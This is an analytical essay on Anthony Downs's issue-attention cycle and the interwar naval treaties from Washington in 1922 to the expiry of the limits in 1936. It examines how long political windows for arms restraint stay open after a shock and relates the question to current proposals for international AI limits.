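# The issue-attention cycle and how long political windows for arms restraint stay open after a shock

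## What a restraint window is and how its length can be measured

After a war, an accident or a public alarm, governments sometimes accept limits on their weapons that they would have refused a few years earlier. That willingness can fade, so negotiators have to finish before it does. The naval treaties between the two world wars are a good case for studying how much time they have, because the agreements, the refusals and the ships can all be dated.

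On 6 February 1922, a little over three years after the First World War Armistice, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped their battle fleets. The official British text, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), commits the five powers to abandoning their current battleship-building programmes.

By the end of 1937 all five naval powers were building battleships again. Britain laid the keels of two on 1 January, as soon as the naval treaties had expired, according to the New Zealand Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937). The United States began its own on 27 October, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *North Carolina III (BB-55)*. Eight days later Japan began the Yamato, which was 62,315 tons according to *Yamato class battleships*, well above the 1922 ceiling of 35,000.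 Italy and France had started earlier, in 1934 and 1935 (*The Treaty Battleships*). Britain, the United States and France signed a successor treaty in March 1936. But Davis, who had led the American delegation, told American senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that Japan and Italy had stayed out of it and that it no longer limited the total size of any country's fleet.

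These dates may mean that the shock of the war held navies back for eighteen years, or that it influenced governments for about three years and the restraint after that came mostly from an agreement that had not yet expired. The record so far fits both readings, so the length of the window depends on which of these one decides to measure.

People who want international limits on artificial intelligence now face the same problem. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies issued warnings and made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Calls to act came within days. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argued that the warnings required urgent work on international law. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent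 AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without waiting for another "warning shot", an alarming incident short of catastrophe. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed appeals by world leaders at the United Nations but asked for practical measures. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* instead recommends drafting rules in advance, ready for a later incident that makes politicians care. Which advice is better depends a good deal on how long such moments last and whether they recur.

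### Shock, window and salience

A *shock* is an event or run of events that makes a danger suddenly prominent. It can be a war, an accident or only a warning. When a shock lasts for years, the measured length of the window depends on the starting date chosen. The First World War ran for more than four years, and its early effect on navies was the opposite of restraint. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes the war as the impetus for more battleships and bigger fleets. The Armistice of 11 November 1918 is a reasonable place to start counting, since the powers could hardly have negotiated limits while they were still fighting. But governments in 1921 were also moved by fear of a new building race, which was growing at the start of the 1920s. Counting from that fear instead gives a shorter interval.

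A *restraint window* is the period after a shock in which rival powers will accept new limits that require them to give something up. The powers must be rivals because a government that trims its own budget has not shown that its competitors will do the same. The limits must be new, so keeping old promises doesn't count, and they must require a sacrifice, which rules out promises not to build what nobody planned to build. The window closes once any power whose participation the others insist on is no longer willing to accept such limits.

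The treaty of March 1936 is close to that last line. Its signatories accepted limits on the size of individual ships but gave up on limiting their number, and Davis recommended it to the senators by saying there was "nothing in it to which we object". If it counts as costly restraint, the window was still open for three of the five powers more than seventeen years after the Armistice. It probably should not count, because the powers cared most about the relative size of their navies and had reached no agreement on that.

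*Salience* is how much a problem occupies people's attention, as distinct from what they believe about it. A voter might have believed in both 1919 and 1927 that another war would be a catastrophe, but by 1927 have worried mostly about wages and rent. Politicians who respond to pressure will notice this drop in salience long before anyone changes their mind about war.

### The five navies and their ships

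In 1914 there were eight great powers, all with strong fleets. By 1921, in Dingman's count, there were five, because Germany and Austria-Hungary had lost the war and Russia had collapsed into civil war. Those five signed the Washington treaty. Britain, the United States and Japan had the largest navies of the five and did most of the later bargaining.

Naval strength before the war meant *capital ships*, that is, battleships and battlecruisers. A battleship carried the heaviest guns and the thickest armour. A battlecruiser was about as large and expensive but had less armour and more speed. Governments bought these ships to defeat an enemy's main fleet or, preferably, to deter it from leaving port. The war somewhat weakened confidence in that approach. Submarines did more damage to British trade than any German battleship, and the main fleets met in strength only once, off Jutland, without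 a decisive result. Admirals still planned for a battle between capital ships, and the Stationery Office text defined a capital ship as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns of more than 8 inches.

*Cruisers* were smaller than battleships and did the work for which a battleship was too valuable or too slow. They scouted for the main fleet, protected merchant ships and hunted the enemy's. An empire with long sea routes needed many of them. The 1922 treaty did not limit their numbers, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, and capped only the size and armament of each ship. A *treaty cruiser* is one built to those caps, at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns.

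Naval treaties can set *quantitative* limits, on the number of ships or total tonnage, and *qualitative* limits, on the size and guns of a single ship. The 1922 treaty set both kinds for capital ships but only qualitative limits for cruisers. The 1936 treaty kept only qualitative limits.

A fleet's strength depends on the size of its rivals' fleets, so every ship that one power adds makes the others less safe even if their own fleets stay the same. Warships also took years to build. The North Carolina took almost three and a half years from keel to commissioning, and the Yamato took four. A government that waited to see a rival's ships afloat would have been years behind, so governments responded to each other's plans. During or soon after the First World War, Britain laid down the huge battlecruiser Hood, the Japanese parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers,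 and Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history up to then. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, told the delegates at Washington that "one program inevitably leads to another," in a speech quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Disputes over naval limits were about ratios, because geography made it hard to say what a fair balance would be. A power with coasts and colonies in several oceans has to divide its fleet, while a power with one ocean to guard can keep its ships together. For this reason the Americans held that a Japanese navy equal to theirs would in practice be superior in the western Pacific. Many Japanese admirals thought that 60 per cent of American strength was too little and 70 per cent about enough.

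A mutual limit was still attractive because, if every navy shrank in proportion, each government saved money and none lost ground. *Die Londoner Flottenkonferenz vom 9.12.35 bis 25.3.36* (1936), a German article on the last of the naval conferences, says the powers had managed to agree, even though their interests at sea were very hard to weigh against each other, because they all wanted to spend less by binding their possible opponents. That motive does not depend on the memory of a war, which makes it harder to credit the treaties to the shock alone.

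### Attention, willingness and compliance

Six dates frame the interwar case. The Geneva dates come from the U.S. Department of State's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, and the date of the London signature comes from the preamble to the 1936 agreement, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

| Event | Date | Time since the Armistice, to the nearest month |
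|---|---|---|
| Armistice | 11 November 1918 | – |
| Signature of the Washington treaty | 6 February 1922 | 3 years 3 months |
| Failure of the Geneva conference | 4 August 1927 | 8 years 9 months |
| Signature of the London treaty | 22 April 1930 | 11 years 5 months |
| Japan's notice to end the Washington treaty | 29 December 1934 | 16 years 2 months |
| Expiry of the Washington treaty | 31 December 1936 | 18 years 2 months |

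During these years, the public stopped paying attention to the danger, and governments became unwilling to sign new and costly limits and stopped complying with the ones they had already signed. People who disagree about how long a restraint window lasts are often measuring different things: public attention, willingness to sign, or compliance.

Attention is the hardest of them to date. Opinion polling hardly existed before the mid-1930s, so historians rely on newspapers, speeches and the behaviour of politicians. By that evidence, attention was high in 1921, when, according to Dingman, popular support for disarmament peaked and President Harding gave way to it. It was low by August 1927, when the collapse of the Geneva conference caused little concern, and again in January 1936, when Japan walked out of the last conference and the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement". By this measure,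 the effect of the war wore off in less than nine years, possibly much less.

Public quiet can reflect confidence as well as indifference, however. Dingman attributes some of the calm of 1927 to peace campaigners' belief that naval limitation was too strong for one bad conference to destroy. Newspaper coverage looks much the same whether the public believes a problem is under control or has grown tired of it, but the two attitudes have very different consequences for a government that wants to reopen talks.

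Willingness is the closest measure of what "restraint window" means, and it leaves firmer evidence, though only at conferences. A signature shows that the window was open that day, and a refusal shows that it was shut, at least for those terms and delegations. The window therefore closed sometime between the Washington signature, three years and three months after the Armistice, and the Geneva failure, eight years and nine months after it.

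The London treaty of 1930 casts doubt on even that. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, places Anglo-American relations at their lowest point after Geneva, yet within three years Britain, the United States and Japan had agreed to limit their cruisers. Geneva may have failed through poor preparation without the window ever really closing, in which case the willingness that followed the war lasted at least eleven years. Alternatively, the stock-market crash of October 1929 may have been a second shock that opened a new window by making governments desperate to save money, in which case the earlier willingness may have lasted fewer than nine years. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about why the powers signed in 1930, not just the dates.

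The powers also stopped being willing to accept restraint at different times. All five signed the Washington treaty in 1922, but only three negotiated at Geneva. By then France and Italy were still bound by the treaty but had in effect dropped out of efforts to extend it. Japan had changed its mind well before it gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 1934. TIME, reporting the notice that week, said the whole world had long expected it.

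Compliance lasted longest, largely for legal reasons. Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936 or two years after a power gave notice, whichever was later. Japan's notice therefore did not release any party immediately. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, pointed out on the day the notice arrived that the provisions would stay in force for another two years. Most of the London treaty's terms also ran to the end of 1936, as the copy at the National Library of New Zealand shows. Its first article, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building. The parties agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy.

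Compliance is fairly easy to check for capital ships, which take years to build in yards that foreigners can watch. Dingman finds that in the first five years the navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed. But compliance can be weak evidence of willingness to accept limits. Britain observed the ban on new battleships until its last day and laid two keels the next day, 1 January 1937. In 1936 it was following a ban that negotiators had agreed in 1930, when Japan was still willing to sign.

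A short window can therefore produce limits that last for years, if governments sign while it is open and the treaty has a distant end date. So almost fifteen years of treaty limits are poor evidence that governments remained willing to accept new limits throughout that time.

The three also don't have to end in a fixed order, such as attention first, willingness once the pressure is off, and compliance last. The economist Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public concern about a problem rises suddenly and then falls while the problem remains largely unsolved, describes only the loss of attention. It is a separate claim that governments lose their willingness on the same schedule, and the London treaty, signed three years after the public reacted to Geneva with indifference, counts against it.

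## Downs's issue-attention cycle and the evidence for it

The American economist Anthony Downs described the cycle in a 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology". Pollution had become a leading national issue within a few years, much faster than the air and water had changed, and Downs wanted to know how long the public would stay interested. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the article, includes his general answer, which was that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long and that their interest rises and falls more or less regardless of whether the problem is getting better or worse. If public concern about arms races works the same way, negotiators have limited time after a shock even when the danger is still growing.

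### The five stages

In the *pre-problem stage* a bad condition already exists and some experts or interest groups worry about it, but most people don't. Downs believed that conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public notices them, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. Peterson (2020), writing for the US National Library of Medicine, notes that urban air pollution also goes back hundreds of years but became an urgent topic only in the 1960s.

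*Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm* comes next, often after a dramatic series of events. Downs's example is the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967. He allowed that an issue can also gain attention for other reasons, so the theory does little to predict when alarm will start. The public becomes frightened but also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon without changing much itself. Downs attributed this confidence partly to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution. The confidence matters as much as the fear, because people who think nothing can be done are unlikely to demand a new law or a treaty. While both last, governments may have what the political scientist John Kingdon later called a policy window, a brief chance to act.

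The enthusiasm weakens at the stage of *realising the cost of significant progress*. People gradually learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and require large groups to give something up. They also learn that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. In Downs's example, growing car use causes congestion and much of the smog, but it also lets millions of people travel as they like, and they keep buying cars. He also wrote that most upper-middle-class white Americans valued living far from poor and black people, so equal access to suburban housing would take away something they wanted to keep. New technology can sometimes remove a harm without such a sacrifice, and Downs thought Americans at first assumed it nearly always could.

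This is the most important part of the theory for arms restraint. Support can fall without anyone deciding that the problem was imaginary. A voter may still believe that smog is dangerous, or that an arms race leads to war, but oppose a particular remedy after learning who would lose from it. Having fewer warships is a popular idea, for example, but the losers become obvious only when someone lists the ships to be cut.

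Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, complained that Downs never made clear whether people learn the cost before or after the government acts. If they learn it before, there may never be a law, but if they learn it while officials are carrying out the law, there is already an agency with a budget, which does not disappear just because the public mood has changed. A treaty signed before its costs are widely understood would have the same advantage.

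The next stage is a *gradual decline of intense public interest*, and Downs thought the shift into it was almost imperceptible. Some people get discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds because it threatens them, and others get bored. By then a newer issue has usually begun to alarm the public and takes up the attention that remains. Climate change lost attention this way in 2020. According to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), web searches for "climate change" had soared to their highest level in years, but by that summer the pandemic dominated the news and searches about environmental issues had fallen to new lows.

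In the *post-problem stage*, the issue stays in the background and occasionally returns to prominence. This stage differs from the period before the alarm because governments may have created institutions and programmes while people were paying attention. Downs observed that these almost always survive. The federal government set up the Office of Economic Opportunity early in its "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, and the office was still running programmes when he wrote, although poverty was no longer a central issue and funding was far below what was needed to reduce it decisively. He concluded that a problem that has been through the cycle usually gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has never discovered.

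### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs did not expect every social problem to follow this path. Those that do, he wrote, generally have three characteristics to some degree.

- Most people do not suffer from the problem nearly as much as some minority does. The minority can number in the millions, but Downs put it at usually under 15 per cent of the population, too few to keep everyone else's attention.
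- The arrangements that cause the suffering give significant benefits to a majority of the population, or to a powerful minority. Downs's example is the rule that reserved motor-fuel taxes for roads, which suited car owners and the highway lobby and left little for the public transport that poor city-dwellers needed.
- The problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being so. Riots held the public's attention while they were on television every night, and interest in their causes fell sharply once they were not.

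These conditions make the theory narrower than its opening lines, in which Downs wrote of "most key domestic problems". They also make it testable in principle, since a problem that hurts nearly everyone should hold attention for longer. Downs said that the length of each stage varies with the issue, and he gave no figures. The theory therefore gives an order of events and some reasons for it, but no number of years to compare with the naval treaties.

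### The forecast for the environment

Downs treated the environment as a test of his idea. According to Power Line, a conservative American blog, he expected this cycle to run longer than most. His own conditions suggest a reason, since dirty air reaches nearly everyone in a city and its victims are therefore not a small minority. But millions of drivers benefited from the cars that produced the smog, which gave him reason to expect attention to decline eventually.

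Public concern about pollution rose steeply between 1965 and 1970. In 1965 the pollster George Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should concentrate on. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of polls up to 1977, reports that 17 per cent chose air and water pollution, which came ninth. In late April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of environmental events, 53 per cent chose it and it came second. Peterson recounts that President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency and signed a much stronger Clean Air Act that same year.

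Polls from the 1970s show different trends in public concern about pollution, depending on the question. When the Harris poll asked people to name the two or three biggest problems themselves, mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970, and by 1977 most people named prices and unemployment instead. This looks like the decline Downs described. But when Harris asked directly about pollution, the share calling air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in late 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Resources for the Future, a research institute, explained the difference by noting that answers to open questions tend to reflect whatever dominates the news.

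The polls also tested whether support would collapse once people understood the cost. The share of Americans who said they would rather pay higher prices and taxes to protect the environment than pay less and have more pollution was 60 per cent in 1975 and 68 per cent in 1977. Mitchell, in *The public speaks again*, put the question to a new sample in the summer of 1978, when inflation was above 10 per cent and Californians had just voted two to one for a tax-cutting measure, and found that 62 per cent agreed. Even among people who called their taxes "very unreasonable", 52 per cent agreed that environmental improvements must continue regardless of cost. Mitchell concluded that the predicted fall in support had not happened.

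That is mostly fair, though the survey contained some signs of decline. Only about one person in three rated air and water pollution as very serious, roughly half the share in Harris's 1976 poll, and 18 to 20 per cent said it was not serious, up from 6 per cent. The share who would protect an endangered species even at the expense of business had fallen from 85 per cent in 1975 to 67 per cent. Mitchell read the lower sense of urgency as growing optimism, which fits with the 72 per cent of respondents who said the country had made at least some progress on pollution. As is usual in such surveys, respondents could also say they would pay higher taxes without having to pay them.

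Later polls showed the same gap. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, found that support for protecting the environment had lasted and risen substantially in the years before they wrote. Around the 2000 presidential election, Gallup found that 83 per cent of Americans agreed with the goals of the environmental movement, but the issue ranked well below crime, drugs and health care as a public concern. Economic downturns did not necessarily reduce concern either. Diepenbrock (2015), in *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession*, quotes the political scientist Robert Rohrschneider, who was surprised to find people as concerned about ecology after the 2008 recession as they had been in 1993 and 2000.

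According to the National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996), Mitchell's explanation was that an issue's salience is different from the strength of people's opinions about it. The salience of the environment fell roughly as Downs had predicted, while opinion mostly held. But the two are not completely separate. In experiments described by CU Boulder, just directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Asking about pollution in a poll also directs attention to it, so direct questions may overstate the everyday level of worry that politicians have to deal with.

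Firm public views may be enough to protect an existing law, even when people pay little attention to the issue. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment*, written in the mid-1990s, suggests that once a society agrees on its goals, people tend to let their elected representatives decide how to reach them. That leaves the details of pollution policy to legislators and regulators, but it would leave the details of naval policy largely to admirals, who wanted ships for their own reasons.

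### What happened to government after attention peaked

Downs based the cycle on his impressions and had no measurements. Peters and Hogwood set out to test it by looking at changes in US federal organisations. They recorded every change they could find in the official *United States Government Manual* between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982, 2,071 in all. Each was an *initiation* (a new body), a *succession* (one body replacing another that did similar work) or a *termination* (a body abolished with no replacement). They then sorted the changes by policy area and decade.

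Almost every area had one clear peak. The percentages in the table give the share of each area's events that fell in its busiest decade.

| Peak decade | Policy areas |
|---|---|
| 1930s | Public works 53%, commerce 33%, agriculture 32% |
| 1940s | Defence 61%, housing and urban affairs 34%, international affairs 32% |
| 1950s | None |
| 1960s | Welfare 40%, transportation 31% |
| 1970s | Environment 67%, energy 54%, health 44%, justice 44%, education 37%, economic policy 34%, natural resources 29% |

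Defence had by far the most events, 411, and 250 of them were in the 1940s. It made up 44 per cent of all organisational change in the federal government that decade. The environment had an even sharper peak, but only 33 events, all after 1960.

To see whether the peaks were related to public attention, Peters and Hogwood compared them with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Of the twelve areas people mentioned, seven had their organisational peak in the same decade as their peak in the polls, four had it in the following decade, and only welfare had it earlier. Government activity therefore tended to accompany or follow public concern. But counting by decade is too coarse to separate the naval powers' signing at Washington from their failure to agree at Geneva, since both happened in the same decade.

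Their best-known result is that five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation) saw more activity after the busiest decade than before it, by 66 per cent on average. They took this as support for Downs's claim that a problem never quite returns to its earlier obscurity. New bodies accounted for part of the increase, but much of the later activity replaced organisations that the government had set up in the first rush. In commerce, for example, such successions rose from 38 per cent of events in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

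The 66 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The "1930s" in their data cover less than seven years, and the "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which lowers the counts before a peak and raises the counts after it. Per year covered, the published counts still show defence more than twice as active after its peak as before, welfare almost twice as active and international affairs about half again as active, but transportation about a fifth less active. Education probably should not be on the list, since their own table shows it peaking in the final period. Housing, which is not on the list, peaked in the 1940s and was less active afterwards. Institutions do seem to outlast attention, but the amount of activity they sustain varies a lot between areas.

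It is also unclear how far a treaty resembles an agency. Peters and Hogwood argue that organisations survive because their staff want to keep their jobs and their clients would lose real benefits. The Washington treaty created no agency or staff, and any party could be free of it after a set date. It was the navies that had employees, budgets and loyal suppliers, so the mechanism that kept the Office of Economic Opportunity alive after people lost interest in poverty would, between the wars, have worked largely in favour of building ships.

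### Objections to the model

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) collected several criticisms of Downs by other scholars. One is that his model follows each issue on its own, although linked issues can raise or suppress attention to each other. Downs did say that a new alarm helps to push out the old one and that parts of an old problem can attach themselves to a new one, but he made little of these links. This is a serious omission for naval limits, because disarmament was tied to taxation, and a government that lost interest in peace could still want cheaper fleets.

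Another criticism is that five stages are too many. The boundary between realising the cost and losing interest is very hard to find in practice, as Downs more or less admitted when he called the change imperceptible. A simple rise and fall would describe most of the polling on pollution just as well, but it would leave out his explanation of why attention falls. That explanation can be tested, because it implies that opposition should grow among the people who would have to pay.

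The critics also say that Downs neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. He wrote that institutions survive, but treated them mainly as leftovers. An agency that publishes annual pollution figures gives newspapers something to report each year. A treaty with a scheduled conference has a similar effect, because governments have to prepare positions even when nobody is alarmed.

News coverage does not always rise and fall as Downs's model describes. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that coverage of climate change went through a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not fall back to its starting level.

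A more basic objection is that people may stop worrying because the government has done something. In the political scientist Christopher Wlezien's *thermostatic model*, the public responds to the gap between the policy it wants and the policy it has, so demand for action falls as the gap closes. Johnson and colleagues (2005) found some evidence of this in American states, where public concern fell when environmental policy was accompanied by better water quality. On this view, falling attention can be a sensible response to success, and attention would return if conditions got worse, whereas the boredom Downs described would be harder to reverse.

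### How fast attention decays

Neither Downs nor Peters and Hogwood measured how fast attention declines. Researchers have used citation records and online data to measure this for other subjects, including scientific papers, patents, songs, films and famous athletes. They find that attention falls quickly at first and then much more slowly, and that a sum of two exponential curves fits the decline better than a single exponential curve.

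The idea behind the formula is that attention has two sources. People talk about something new, and this talk, or *communicative memory*, dies away fast. Some of it also turns into records such as articles and books, and the attention that people pay to these records, or *cultural memory*, lasts longer. Write u for attention from talk and v for attention from records, with t for time in years. Then

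du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Here p is the yearly rate at which talk is lost, r is the rate at which it turns into records, and q is the rate at which attention to the records fades. At the start there is only talk, in an amount N, and there are no records. Adding u and v gives total attention S at time t:

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The first term inside the brackets shrinks fast and the second shrinks slowly, because p is normally much larger than q.

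Suppose that attention starts at N = 100, with p = 0.75, r = 0.10 and q = 0.05. These values are only an illustration and do not describe any real political issue. The formula becomes

S(t) = 87.5e^(−0.85t) + 12.5e^(−0.05t)

Attention falls by about half in the first year, to 49. The decline then slows, and attention is at 18 after three years, 11 after five and 8 after ten.

If attention to wars faded like this, estimating the length of a restraint window would still require knowing how much attention politicians need before they will accept limits that require sacrifices. If they need 15 per cent of the peak, the window in this example closes after about three and a half years. At 10 per cent it lasts almost six years, and at 8 per cent it lasts nine. Counting from the Armistice, the shortest of these windows closes at roughly the date of the Washington treaty and the longest at roughly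 the date of the Geneva failure. Because attention declines so slowly in the long tail, a small change in the unknown threshold moves the closing date by years, and better data on attention would not help much.

The speed of decay also depends heavily on the subject. The fast phase lasted about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for biographies of athletes, and the formula gives no way to tell which of these a war or a naval race would resemble more. Another weakness is that the figures for songs, films and athletes come from comparing old and new ones at a single moment rather than following each one over time.

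Some of this decay may be getting faster. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that a popular hashtag on Twitter stayed among the fifty most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. They suggest that people exhaust each topic sooner because they produce and consume more material. Hashtags are poor evidence that political windows are shrinking at the same rate, because a hashtag can vanish overnight while the government department responsible for the subject goes on working. Treaties depend on a fairly small number of ministers, officials and legislators, who may still be thinking about a danger long after the public has moved on, or may never have shared its alarm. Armaments, unlike songs, can also become dangerous again when people ignore them, and a rival's new building programme would revive attention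 in a way the formula doesn't account for.

### Disarmament after 1918

Downs wrote about American domestic problems and attributed part of the cycle to a specifically American optimism, which makes his account a poor starting point for studying a treaty between five powers. A multilateral agreement also needs several governments to be willing at the same time, so the country whose public loses interest first can matter more than the average level of interest across countries.

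Downs's requirement that only a minority should suffer seems wrong for the years after 1918, because the war had hurt whole populations through family deaths, shortages and taxes. Peters and Hogwood doubted for a related reason that wars belong in the model at all. They separated issues that begin with a crisis, such as a war, from the kind Downs had in mind, and remarked that nobody could have expected the Second World War to fade away as it went through the attention cycle.

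But by 1921 the fighting was over, and the diplomats were dealing with a naval race that might cause another war. Hardly anyone was yet suffering from that race, except as a taxpayer. Downs argued that people stop attending to a problem that does not hurt them directly, and a possible war some years away fits this well, even though the last war had hurt nearly everyone. We cannot determine from his theory how long the memory of that war kept people thinking about a possible new one, and it probably differed between a bereaved family and a voter too young to have fought.

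The requirement that somebody important benefits from the cause of the problem fits much better. Shipyards, steelmakers and naval officers gained from building programmes. More importantly, much of the public believed that a strong fleet protected its trade and its empire. Giving up ships could therefore look like a sacrifice by the whole nation as well as by a few industries, and a government could not easily buy off the losers.

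War was exciting to read about, but the details of naval limitation held very little excitement once there was no fighting to report. A newspaper reader who cared deeply about preventing another war might still not follow an argument over the tonnage of cruisers. Interest in the causes of the city riots fell in a similar way after the violence was no longer on television.

Two of the three conditions hold reasonably well for the peacetime naval race, and the first holds only if one excludes the war itself. Attention was therefore likely to decline in the 1920s, though boredom need not have been the cause. The 1922 treaty led to the scrapping of ships and a pause in building battleships, which gave people some reason to relax.

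Downs's account of costs is more useful for examining this period than his account of boredom. If he was right, resistance should have grown when the general wish for smaller navies turned into a decision about particular ships, and it should have come from those who stood to lose them. The Washington treaty required such decisions, but all five powers signed it in 1922, so large and visible losses were evidently not enough by themselves to make them refuse.

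## From the Armistice to the Washington Treaty, 1918 to 1922

The Washington Treaty was signed 39 months after the Armistice. About 25 of those months passed before an American senator proposed that the three largest navies reduce their warship building together. The United States took another seven months to approach the other powers, and the conference opened four months later. The delegates then finished the treaty in less than three months. Most of the delay therefore came before the bargaining began, when memories of the war were freshest.

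### The quarrel at Paris

Britain and the United States spent the first months of peace threatening each other with new ships. The Americans had started a three-year building programme in 1916. In 1917 they suspended work on its battleships to build escorts against German submarines, but they intended to resume it. In late October 1918, with an armistice close, President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress for a second programme at least as large as the first (Jones 2009, *The Naval Battle of Paris*).

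Wilson wanted Britain to accept "freedom of the seas", which would have protected neutral trade from British blockades. When the British Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, resisted, Wilson threatened to build the strongest navy American resources allowed. Lloyd George answered that Britain would "spend her last guinea" to stay ahead. Wilson later dropped the demand, but he still needed British support for the League of Nations, the new body he hoped would keep the peace.

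The dispute peaked at the Paris peace conference in March 1919, when Admiral William Benson, the head of the US Navy, and his British counterpart nearly cursed each other. The next day Benson told the British navy minister that a policy of supremacy at all costs would mean war between the two countries. On 6 April Wilson prepared to go home, and within days his adviser Edward House and the British negotiator Lord Robert Cecil settled the dispute. The United States would drop the second programme, which Congress had not yet authorised, and lay down no more ships from the first until the two countries reached a naval agreement.

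Five months after the Armistice, Britain and the United States, both exhausted, could agree only to postpone the question of naval building. Wilson had told his navy secretary that the new programme was "essential to our purpose here", and a government that uses the threat of an arms race to win something else has a reason to maintain that threat. Jones thinks the tactic backfired, because Britain already supported most of what Wilson wanted.

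Wilson told Americans that they could join the League or arm themselves for a world without it, and the Senate then rejected the treaty that would have made the United States a member. In December 1920 the outgoing navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, urged President-elect Warren Harding to call a disarmament conference, but American military spending was still rising, according to Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament*. That month Harding called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine".

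*Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), New Zealand's official report on the Washington talks, describes British plans to reply with four ships of nearly 50,000 tons, at about £10 million each.

### Borah's resolution and the invitation

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, had fought to keep the United States out of the League and wanted to show that staying out did not require a bigger navy. In mid-December 1920 he proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan halve their naval construction for five years. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) welcomed the plan as action after much talk.

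Congress later dropped the figure of one half. In January the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a version that called for prompt negotiation of a treaty to reduce the three programmes over five years, according to the Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). In May the Senate unanimously passed Borah's text as an amendment to the bill that funded the navy. The House of Representatives followed with a vote of 330 to 4, according to a cable report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. By then the text called for reductions "to an extent to be agreed".

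Almost every member of Congress had therefore voted for a cut without specifying its size. This fits Downs's point about costs, since nobody yet knew which ships or shipyards would be cut. The vote still had effects abroad. Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, shows that on 30 May a member asked Lloyd George to stop spending on new warships until the outcome in Washington was clear. Lloyd George replied that no invitation had arrived.

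Borah's own case was mostly about money. In *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, Borah (1921) argued that taxes could not come down until spending on armaments did, and that cuts elsewhere in government would make little difference. He also thought naval competition was itself a cause of war. After twenty years of it, he wrote, the United States and Japan could end up fighting over some worthless rock in the Pacific. He therefore opposed the Australian prime minister's view that the powers should settle their Pacific disputes before discussing ships.

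Harding took office intending to finish the building programme, but the historian John Maurer concludes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Congress forced him to act. On 8 July 1921 the State Department informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference, according to the American delegates' report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It proposed that the powers discuss naval limits together with the disputes in the Pacific and the Far East.

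Harding's private aims were less peaceful than his invitation suggested. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept an American offer, but thought they would be blamed for refusing. Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others would not agree, the United States would race them in building ships. A refusal would also have helped him win congressional approval for the ships.

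### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon's model of policymaking, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, helps explain why 1921 went better than 1919. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently. In the *problem stream*, people come to see a condition as a matter for government. In the *policy stream*, specialists develop proposals. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as technically workable and easy to carry out. The *politics stream* consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. A policy window is a chance to join the three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting.

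Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that a proposal may have to exist before politicians take an interest in a problem, because their attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution. They write that many windows open but most close unused.

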